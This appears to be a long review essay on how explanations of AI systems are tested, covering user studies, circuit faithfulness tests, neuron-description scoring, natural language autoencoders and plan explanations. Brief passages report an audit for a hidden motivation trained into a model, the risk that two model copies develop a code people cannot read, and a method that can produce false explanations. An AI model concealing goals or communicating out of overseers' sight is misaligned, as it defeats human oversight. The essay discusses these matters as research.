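*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used counterfactual simulation to test explanations that the language model GPT-4 had written for its own answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

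Hong and Roth count this as a measurable gain, but with about 700 predictions in each round, it amounts to roughly 15 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the related question, but they could also mislead. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can draw people away from a correct prediction.

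### Decisions made with the explanation

In everyday use, people seldom need to predict a system's output, because the system gives it to them, but they do need to decide what to do about it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

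In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation to help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
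| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Someone who ran only the prediction task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally informative and that people preferred the similar meals. But when people judged the meals themselves, they preferred the list of ingredients, although it left them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect the tasks differ because people avoid effort when they can. Predicting the AI forces them to study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can just accept the recommendation.

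*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also found that people who can predict a system don't necessarily make better decisions. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. A control group had no model. The model's price for each ordinary apartment was the same in every version, so only its presentation differed.

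People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting what price the model would give. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact version with its formula hidden, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by following it. The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

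The effect on correcting errors was small. The reported test statistics imply that seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation between people, and about 3% in a repeat with 750 people and lower prices. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

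A decision test should separate the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong, because an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will look good when the system is right. *Learning from How Users Interpret* notes that, in its own data, accepting a recommendation isn't evidence of a better decision. Even a well-designed decision test measures more than understanding, because a customer may know exactly how far her debt has to fall but not have the money to pay it down.

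### Explanations that teach

Michie's criterion, which he called ultra-strong machine learning, is also based on what people can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that it "turns explanation into an empirical question". Besold and Uckelman's version scores the user and the system together, but Muggleton and colleagues test the human alone, after the machine has taught her. This test is harder to pass, because someone who just copies a good system's answers will perform well only while the system is there.

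Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that a system could meet the criterion. Their system, Metagol, learns rules, written as logic programs, from examples. People who studied the same examples failed to work out the relation behind them, but people given Metagol's definition could apply it correctly. Evidently, people can understand some ideas easily once they are stated, even if the ideas are hard to discover.

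Later work in this line of research measures the benefit of an explanation as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τ_h is the average score of people who studied only examples. The difference can be negative. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned to play a simple two-person game. Some explanations made them significantly better than people who learned unaided, and others significantly worse.

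*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) accounts for this with a "cognitive window". According to the paper, an explanation does harm when learning from it requires searching through more possibilities than a person's working memory can handle. It has no benefit when following it takes at least as much mental effort as a solution that needs less background knowledge. The same explanation could therefore fall inside the window for one person and outside it for another.

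The most recent test had a mixed result. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose tests that halve the number of possible fault locations. One group learned from examples alone, another received explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and a third received short explanations by experts. Everyone then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

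The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning alone, although other language models had rated them highly. The experts' short explanations helped people who had performed better at the start. Ai and colleagues call these results exploratory and suspect the machine-written explanations were too complex for the task.

### What an average hides

All of these trials compare averages, which may describe hardly any of the participants. Baer and colleagues' participants averaged 69% with the fully correct heatmap, but they formed two clusters, one near guessing and the other well above it. An E_ex of zero could mean that an explanation made no difference to anyone, or that it helped 30 people in 100 and confused another 30.

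Suppose the bank tests two letters, one giving the customer's debt figure and the other giving the rule. It sends each letter to a separate, randomly chosen group, and 60% of each group understand the letter they receive. If those rates hold for all customers, between 20 and 60 in every 100 would understand whichever letter they received. The minimum is 20 because the two sets of 60 add up to 120, which is 20 more than the number of customers. The maximum is 60 because the same 60 people could understand both letters.

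| Customers in 100 | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both letters would work | 20 | 60 |
| Only the debt figure would work | 40 | 0 |
| Only the rule would work | 40 | 0 |
| Neither would work | 0 | 40 |

With the smallest overlap, the bank could make itself understood to every customer by sending each the right letter, but with the largest, 40 customers would understand neither letter. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because nobody in the trial reads both letters. A bigger trial would make the 60% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how large the overlap is.

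The bank can narrow the range by finding out what customers know before it assigns the letters. Suppose 50 of the 100 know the rule but not their record, like Ana, and the other 50 know their record but not the rule, like Ben. The trial might then show that the debt figure works for all 50 of the first group and 10 of the second, while the rule works for 10 of the first and all 50 of the second. Each letter still works for 60 people, but both letters must now work for exactly 20, 10 from each group. Real groups rarely divide this clearly, so a preliminary test will usually narrow the range without reducing it to a single number.

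### Testing the same person twice

If the bank gave both letters to the same customers, the first could affect how they understood the second. Once Ana knows her debt figure, the bank can't find out whether the rule would have helped her without it. Doctors can sometimes compare painkillers in the same patient by waiting for one to wear off before giving another, but the bank can't count on customers forgetting an explanation that worked.

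The bank could find the overlap by having everyone read both letters, if people kept what they learned and a failed letter had no effect on them. Everyone would then understand if the overlap was 20, but only 60 people would if it was 60. However, a letter that fails on its own can still teach its reader something. Some customers may know neither the rule nor their record, and need both letters. If the overlap is 60 and the 40 customers for whom neither letter works alone are all like this, everyone will understand after reading both, and the bank will wrongly conclude that the overlap is 20.

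Buçinca and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the explanations. Each person saw one kind in the first half of the session and the other in the second, in random order, so neither kind always had the advantage of coming second. But counterbalancing doesn't show how a person would have responded to the later explanation without the earlier one. Comparing only the first halves would avoid that problem, but then the experiment would compare separate groups of people, each seeing one kind of explanation.

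The participants also saw different meals in each half, so they couldn't reuse an answer. A bank could similarly use invented applications, with a new rule for each letter. This reduces what people carry over from one letter to the next, and it works well for comparing two styles of letter. It helps less in finding out which letter would explain to a customer why the bank refused her own application.

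When everyone goes through the conditions in the same order, the effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Hong and Roth's participants saw the explanation on their second attempt at the same question, so a second look may account for some of the small gain. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust ratings rose between a baseline phase and a phase with explanations. Among people who received rules as explanations, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. But their familiarity ratings for the system rose too, and longer use alone could have caused that. A group that goes through both phases without explanations would show how much of the change comes from repetition.

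Researchers can also measure what people think before they see anything. In their third experiment, with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning the model. They could then calculate how far each person moved towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is her final estimate and m is the model's price. A value of 1 means she adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it. Without u₁, someone who changed her mind completely would look the same as someone who had agreed with the model all along.

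But making a first estimate seems to have changed the participants. Those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. Something similar may have happened when Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the explanations with similar meals, as people in the prediction task had, possibly because talking made them study the explanations more closely. To check for such effects, a tester can give the preliminary questions to half of each group and compare the two halves.

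## Testing an explanation without the person it is for

A bank can ask its customers what they understood, but much of the research on explaining AI systems has no such readers to ask. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often check an explanation against the system itself, or give it to another model and see what that model can do with it.

### Checking an explanation against the system

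Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. To test it, researchers change something and check whether the result matches what the explanation predicts. If the bank's letter says that Ana was refused because her debt was above 40% of her income, a tester can run the program again with her debt at 38% and everything else unchanged, even if she has never read the letter. If the program still refuses her, the letter was wrong or incomplete.

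Changing one thing at a time can mislead, as with an applicant who has both high debt and a missed payment. The same problem affects circuits, small sets of a network's parts that supposedly do a particular job, because when a researcher removes one part, another may take over.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three standard tests for circuits. In these tests, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and F is the result on the task.

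- Faithfulness: C alone gives about the same result as M.
- Completeness: C and M still give similar results after someone removes the same parts from both. For every set K of parts in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every part of C makes a difference to the result, at least once certain other parts are gone.

The bank's rule shows how they work. Its parts are *Debt* and *Missed*, and removing a part means setting it to 0. For the applicant with both problems, a circuit containing only *Debt* gives a refusal, as the whole rule does. If *Debt* is removed from both the circuit and the rule, the circuit has no parts left and accepts her, but the rule still refuses her for the missed payment. The difference is |0 − 1| = 1, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both parts passes all three tests. Under Halpern and Pearl's ban on padding, the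 bank could not cite both facts, so the circuit tests lead to the more useful answer here.

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a network's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram of the model's internal activity suggested that the model first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the diagram had been wrong about Texas, the swap would probably not have had this effect. The diagram came from a substitute network that imitates the model, so getting this answer from the model itself makes the test more convincing.

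### Faithful and useless

A record of every calculation a neural network performed is a perfectly faithful explanation of its output. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record is also a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but they say it is seldom a good explanation because it is long and not very illuminating. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) says that the entire history of an output, including the model, its training and its data, is not an explanation at all, because nobody can take it in.

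Even a short explanation can fail. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. The more activity there is in a certain group of pixels, the more likely it rates a jam. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, the rule makes sense, and a reader can work out that roadworks might make the system unreliable. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule is just as simple and faithful, but the reader can't connect it with anything she knows about traffic. If they show a car park across the city, she knows where the activity is but not why it would predict a jam at the junction.

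A faithfulness test therefore doesn't affect Besold and Uckelman's third step. It checks how an account relates to a system, which is close to checking for explanation simpliciter, and the result doesn't depend on what is in anybody's mind. The bank still needs a separate test of whether the account explains anything to Ana.

### One model describes, another predicts

One way to test an explanation without the person it is for is to give it to a model instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. A neuron in a language model responds to each token (a word or part of a word), and the strength of its response is called its activation. One model receives texts with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another model, the simulator, receives only the description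 and some text, and predicts the activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a typical procedure. The researchers rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and took the 20 text fragments with the strongest responses. GPT-4 wrote the description from five of these, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions.

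In an invented example, much shorter than a real test, the description is "words for liabilities" and the text is "The bank refused her loan because of debt". One simulator classifies a loan as a liability because the borrower has to repay it, while another classifies it as an asset, as a bank's accountant would for a loan to a customer.

| | The | bank | refused | her | loan | because | of | debt |
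|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Borrower's reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Accountant's reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If a is the actual activation, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The averages are 2.5 for the actual activations, 2 for the borrower's reading and 1 for the accountant's. The borrower's reading scores 104/√(118 × 96) ≈ 0.98, and the accountant's scores 60/√(118 × 56) ≈ 0.74. The neuron, the description and the text are the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from how each simulator interprets "liabilities".

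OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 in its announcement of the same title. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description may only capture something that correlates with the neuron's activity, and that it leaves out how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

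Later tests confirmed this problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions predicted only half of the neurons' actual responses. The researchers then intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they played the causal role the descriptions suggested.

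### Scores without the description

Researchers now describe features more often than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and these features tend to be easier to describe than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two simpler tasks for scoring the descriptions. In detection, a model predicts whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that gets the words right but not the contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both. EleutherAI, a research group that released software for these tasks, estimated that 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000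 using earlier methods.

Researchers use the scores to compare methods as well as descriptions. For example, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) bases the claim in its title partly on higher detection and fuzzing scores.

But a high score doesn't prove that the description helped. In the loan example, someone who always bet on the last word without reading the description would also score 0.74. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found similar shortcuts in real test data. Neuronpedia, a website that stores feature descriptions, cuts its example texts so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Always predicting the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732.

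The fuzzing tests had a different flaw, which was that a rule could do well on them by counting marked tokens, without using the description. Texts that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 in texts that did. Chen tried a rule that only counts the marks and is given the number that non-activating texts have. Across 500 features of a small GPT-2 model, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. A rule that wasn't given the number still beat them on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

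Chen argues that a score of 0.838 can't be credited to the description when a rule that ignores the description does better. He doesn't show that the language models took these shortcuts, and the one he rechecked scored about the same after he removed the clues from the marks. He also doesn't show that published rankings are wrong.

He proposes a control much like the empty explanations that Shymanski and colleagues gave people. A scorer should do better with the real description than any rule that ignores it, and should lose that advantage when given another feature's description. On texts cut at random points, the commercial model Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The real descriptions clearly helped, though much less than the original scores suggest.

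Chen also cites two 2026 studies that found sparse autoencoders score almost as well with random network weights or random features as with trained ones. A model can evidently describe when a feature is active even if the feature has no role in what the network has learned.

### Translating activity into text

A newer method describes a model's whole internal state at one point in a text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model turns the state, a long list of numbers, into a few English phrases. Another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from those phrases. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds.

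The researchers report the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt state) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

For three Claude models, the rebuilt states have about 20% to 40% of the error that guessing the mean would give, a score of about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify a state without explaining what that state does. For example, a clerk with access to a bank's archive can use the file number "Application 20417" to retrieve everything about Ana's application, but Ana learns nothing from the number. The training objective also doesn't require readable English. The developers keep the text readable by first training the writing copy on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting too far from that style. Without these measures, the two copies might develop a code that worked well between them but that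 people couldn't understand.

There is evidence that a text can be good enough to rebuild the model's state from and still contain false statements. The texts sometimes misstate what the model has just read, for example by including a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rebuilt states become more accurate with training, but these errors do not become rarer.

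The writing copy might also ignore the internal state and merely rephrase nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence against this. Three versions of a model, each hiding a different secret word, read the same text, and the method produced three different descriptions.

Anthropic also measured whether the texts helped an auditor find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time without them. The success rate is still low, but it is better evidence of explanation than the reconstruction score, because the auditor had to use the texts for something other than rebuilding the state.

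### The stand-in as a reader

In all these methods, the model that reads the description takes the place of the explainee. It has something like an epistemic state, since its predictions depend on what it learned in training and how it interprets the words. So the score measures how well the description explains the feature *to that model*, and Besold and Uckelman's first premise applies to the model as much as to Ana.

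The choice of stand-in therefore matters. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write and to score descriptions. If that model uses "liabilities" in an unusual sense, it will both write and read the word in that sense, and the score won't reveal the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two models test each other's descriptions. This should catch the quirks of either model, but not descriptions that rely on information both models have and a human reader lacks.

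Another method, surprisal scoring, accounts for what the reader already knows. It measures how much a feature's description improves a model's predictions of the texts that activate the feature. This subtracts what the model could have predicted without the description, much as Povich compares what a person can rule out with and without an explanation.

Models have an advantage over people in such tests. The bank can show each of its two letters to a fresh copy of the same simulated reader and find out directly how many of these readers would understand both, which it couldn't do with customers. The stand-in's state also isn't private in the strong sense, because researchers can record its internal activity and rerun it as often as they like. But the bank wants to know about its customers, and these results are only about models.

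The bank could try to close the gap by instructing a model to play a particular customer, who knows the bank's rule but hasn't seen her record. The model would have to act as if it didn't know things it does know. People who have just learned an answer can have trouble imagining not knowing it, and a model may similarly have trouble playing someone who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio.

Experiments are needed to tell whether models are good stand-ins for people. Ai and colleagues' study of faulty circuits is a reason for caution, because language models gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help people. Models have also been tested as writers of explanations. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of neurons than people did, while EleutherAI later called the two similar. But a model that writes like a person can still be a poor test of what a particular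 person would understand.

To check a simulated reader, researchers would have to give people and models the same explanations and questions. Matching averages would not be enough, because the simulation might be wrong about which people understood. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how systems produce explanations, accordingly treats the recipient's understanding as something to observe separately.

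### Standards that need no reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network can be right regardless of who reads it. In their view, a network that handles new cases well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", in the form of computations on concepts it has learned. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the internal states it predicts match the network's at every layer. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

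Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their argument that an ur-explanation exists on one from the philosophy of science. Realists say that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the same of a network that succeeds on new cases, and of an account that correctly predicts the network's states layer by layer. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow so easily, because accounts at more than one level of detail can predict the states correctly, and the full record of calculations predicts them perfectly.

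Researchers therefore need a way to choose between accounts. They have already faced this problem with two published explanations of the same model, which both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, including accuracy, simplicity and success on new data. One measure combines the first two:

log(accuracy) − complexity

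An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise this figure. The full record of calculations is accurate, but its complexity greatly lowers its figure.

Measuring simplicity may still depend on the reader, though. One of their measures is the length of an explanation given a background theory. An explanation that mentions a Fourier transform is short if the background includes that concept and much longer if someone has to define it. The measure is objective once the background is fixed, but someone has to choose the background, as with Povich's standard audience.

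A method called compact proofs comes closest to testing an explanation without a reader. Researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy can't fall below a certain level. A better explanation guarantees a higher level or allows a proof that takes less computation. A computer checks the proof, so nobody's background knowledge affects the result. Researchers don't yet know how to get useful guarantees this way for large models, and a short proof may still be unreadable.

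Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the *best* explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They only deny that its faithfulness does.

### The case for an audience

For Räz, an explanation must be grounded in facts and people must be able to grasp it. These requirements often conflict, because many accounts can be grasped only if they leave things out or distort them. In science, he says, the community rather than each individual decides what counts as graspable, and the community can be wrong. A layperson may need a simplified version, ideally with an expert who can tell her where it departs from the full account.

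Nyrup and Robinson think we can say objectively how explainable a system is, but only after specifying the audience and the purpose. They compare explainability with height. A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, and both judgments are objective.

Nyrup and Robinson accept the awkward consequence that the positions of the stars could sometimes be a good explanation. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining this is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. If the relatives believe in astrology, an explanation based on the stars could serve that purpose. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is rarely the only purpose, and that giving the relatives nothing more could be manipulative. They therefore object to the choice of purpose rather than to the lack of a real cause.

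The Dallas circuit shows how much these views differ in practice. The verdicts below come from applying each view to four possible accounts of why the model answered "Austin".

| Account | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Räz | Nyrup and Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of every calculation | Faithful, but a poor explanation | Not an explanation, because nobody can grasp it | Of little use to any human audience |
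| A diagram of the steps through Texas, tested by swapping in California | Successful, if it matches the model's internal states closely enough | Successful for experts, if it states its simplifications | Good for a researcher who wants to change the model's answers |
| "It works out the state, then names the capital." | Too coarse to be a full mechanistic explanation | A useful sketch for laypeople, with guidance on what it omits | Good for someone who wants to predict answers about other cities |
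| "It has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin." | Unfaithful | Fails, because the facts are wrong | Bad for predicting or changing the model |

These views agree about the false account and largely about the tested diagram. They would disagree most if the circuit relied on a concept that no human could ever learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation would still exist, and an account could still match it. On Räz's view there would be no explanation, and on Nyrup and Robinson's the circuit would not be explainable to any human audience for a purpose that required the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks contain few or no important concepts of this kind, but they offer no argument that this is true and admit that if it is false, their field may not be able to explain these systems to people.

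## One fixed answer for many people

Besold and Uckelman conclude that a decision system has no single answer guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone. They present this as a consequence of privacy, but privacy has little to do with whether one answer can work for everybody.

Suppose the bank could read every applicant's mind and saw that Ana needs her debt figure and Ben needs the rule. A letter giving only one of these would still leave one of them without an explanation. Now suppose the bank can find out nothing about its applicants, but all of them happen to know the rule and not their own records. A letter giving the applicant's debt figure would explain the refusal to every one of them, although the bank would never know that it had.

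Shvo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to people who are alike in this way. Two epistemic states match if they contain the same beliefs and would still do so after any series of revisions. Whatever explains an event to one person then explains it to the other. This follows directly from their definition of explanation, which mentions only what a person believes after taking in an answer. Nobody has to know that the two states match. If people always know what they themselves believe, each member of a matching pair will even be right about the other's beliefs, without any access to the other's mind. (Full matching is far more than the bank needs. Two applicants who disagree about football can still be alike in what they know about the loan.)

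A defender of the argument could point to the word "guaranteed". If the bank can't see into its applicants' minds, it can't promise that a letter will work, even if the letter happens to suit them all. That is true of a letter that suits only one kind of reader, but if a letter works for every possible kind, the bank doesn't need to know which kind it has. The argument's last step therefore depends on whether such a letter exists.

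### An answer for Ana and Ben

People can need different information and still get it from the same answer. The bank can write to both Ana and Ben, "We refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and yours is 46%." Ana already knew the rule and learns the figure, while Ben already knew the figure and learns the rule. Similarly, someone asked about the red car could give all five answers and so include the right one for each setting, though the police officer might not stay to hear them all.

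Shvo and colleagues define this kind of joint explanation. From the perspective of an explainer *i*, a statement α explains βⱼ to person *j* and βₖ to person *k* if

Bᵢ Expl(*j*, α, βⱼ) ∧ Bᵢ Expl(*k*, α, βₖ)

and so on for any further people. Without the Bᵢ, the formula describes an answer that really does explain to each person, and not only in the explainer's opinion. In the wet floor example, Mary could tell both housemates about the rain and the hole at once.

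Each person has a separate β because the definition allows people to want different things explained. Shvo and colleagues mention cooperative card games such as Hanabi, where a player makes one public remark about someone's cards and hopes that each of the others will work out something different from it. The definition also covers Cleo, who wants to know what the debt limit is for. If the bank adds to its letter that customers above 40% fail to repay much more often, it answers her question as well.

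The same differences between people can let someone explain a thing to one listener while keeping it from another. Shvo and colleagues describe a parent who wants to explain something to the other parent in front of their child without the child understanding. The parent has to rely on something only the adults know.

Shvo and colleagues treat brevity as a preference, not part of the definition, so an answer can include things the person already knows and still be an explanation. But added information can also raise new doubts. For Ana's sister, who has never heard that managers sometimes waive the limit, the debt figure fully explains why the bank refused her. If the bank mentions waivers to help applicants who might ask for one, she has to consider that a manager may have waived the limit for her and that the bank refused her for some other reason. The bank can remove this doubt by adding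 that nobody waived the limit in her case, but that makes the letter even longer.

### Covering every possible user model

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) presents an algorithm that robots can use to find one explanation of their plan that works for every person they consider possible. A planning model contains the starting point, the goal and the available actions, along with what each action requires, what it changes and the resources it uses. The robot chooses the plan that uses the fewest resources according to its own model. It also has a user model, which represents what the person it works with believes about the task. If the two models differ, the plan may look wasteful or impossible to that person.

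In this approach, an explanation is a set of corrections to the user model. It succeeds if the robot's plan is also optimal in the corrected model. In earlier work, the same group looked for the shortest such set when the robot knew exactly what the person believed. The 2018 algorithm drops that assumption. The robot marks the points it is unsure about, and *k* such points give 2ᵏ possible user models.

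In the paper's main example, a robot searches a damaged building while a human commander follows its progress on an old map. The robot is unsure about four things the commander may believe, which gives 16 possible user models. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the user models in which it works. A "conformant" explanation works in all 16 models, so its robustness is 1.

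The algorithm doesn't have to check the 16 models one by one:

1. It builds the easiest possible model, with every uncertain point settled in the way that helps most (every doubtful path is open, for example), and the hardest, with every point settled the other way.
2. It applies a set of corrections to both models, starting with no corrections and trying the cheapest sets first.
3. It checks that the robot's plan can be carried out in the hardest model and that no plan in the easiest model is cheaper.
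4. It stops at the first set of corrections that passes both checks.

A plan that works in the hardest model works in all the others. If no plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in any other model, because every plan possible in the others is also possible in the easiest. With 16 user models, the algorithm took about 292 seconds on average, compared with 936 seconds for finding a separate explanation for each model. With only two models, it saved no time.

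A conformant explanation always exists in this setting, because in the worst case the robot can correct every point on which the models might differ. So the last step of Besold and Uckelman's argument is false for these idealised listeners, because a single answer is guaranteed to explain the plan to all of them, even if the robot doesn't know which one it is talking to.

But the robot does need to know what the possibilities are. If the commander's real beliefs aren't among the 16 models, the guarantee doesn't hold. If privacy leaves the robot knowing almost nothing about her, it has to allow for many more possibilities, and the explanation may become very long.

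Sreedharan and colleagues measured that cost on 15 standard planning problems. Their conformant explanations contained 56 corrections in total. Only 31 of these concerned points on which the robot was sure what the user believed. The other 25 were there in case the user needed them. In the damaged building, for example, the explanation had three corrections, and the commander already knew one of them. The researchers warn that such redundancy can annoy people and make them trust the robot less. They had no human readers in these tests, however. They created each "human" by deleting five random conditions from a planning problem. (They also describe versions that ask the user first.)

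The algorithm treats several listeners as one listener whose beliefs are uncertain. *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an earlier version by the same researchers, describes how to merge the listeners' models. A condition counts as certain if it appears in everyone's model and uncertain if it appears in only some. In their example, the robot has to explain a plan to the commander and to a teammate inside the building. Both need to hear that one path is blocked and another is open. The teammate also needs to hear that a third path is open, which the commander already believes.

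Merging models is overcautious because it introduces readers who don't exist. Ana and Ben differ in whether they know the rule and whether they know the record, so there are four possible readers: Ana, Ben, Cleo and someone who knows neither. Here this does no harm, because the rule and the record together also explain the refusal to someone who knows neither. In other cases, the system may add corrections for combinations of beliefs that none of its listeners holds.

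The bank could write a different letter to each person, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that explanations computed separately may be inconsistent, which could confuse teammates who compare them. They also say that a robot with several listeners may have to choose between saving time with one explanation for everybody and tailoring one to each person. The better choice may depend on the task and how the team works together.

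### What followed

Later researchers relaxed some of the method's other assumptions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that the original approach assumed a user who could reason as well as the planner. Some newer methods look for the simplest version of the robot's model that can be used to answer a question. The survey also reports an extension in which the corrections no longer have to be true, so the same process can produce false explanations.

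*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaced the explicit user model with a simple learned one that predicts which information would help. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the approach to uncertain knowledge. In its account, the original method assumes that the system's own model is correct. A bank shouldn't assume this if a clerk may have entered the wrong payment.

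Checking that a plan is the best one is also not always possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation needs the best plan. It considers systems in which some quantities change continuously and others in jumps. Finding the best plan for these systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

People don't usually try to cover every possibility when they explain things. *WatChat* (2024), a study of explanations for confusing computer programs, examined whether people correct one likely misconception or "cover their bases" by giving all the relevant information. Individuals often addressed only some of the points that might have helped, and different people addressed different ones. Each person seems to have guessed what the user had misunderstood and written an explanation to correct it.

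Guessing what a reader knows is harder when the reader could be anyone. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, studied reports for whoever takes over an unfinished task. That person may not have been chosen yet, so the system can't ask what she knows. For this reason, the researchers decided against a user model. Their system combines an automatic log with the outgoing worker's notes, and they score each report by how much searching it would save a successor.

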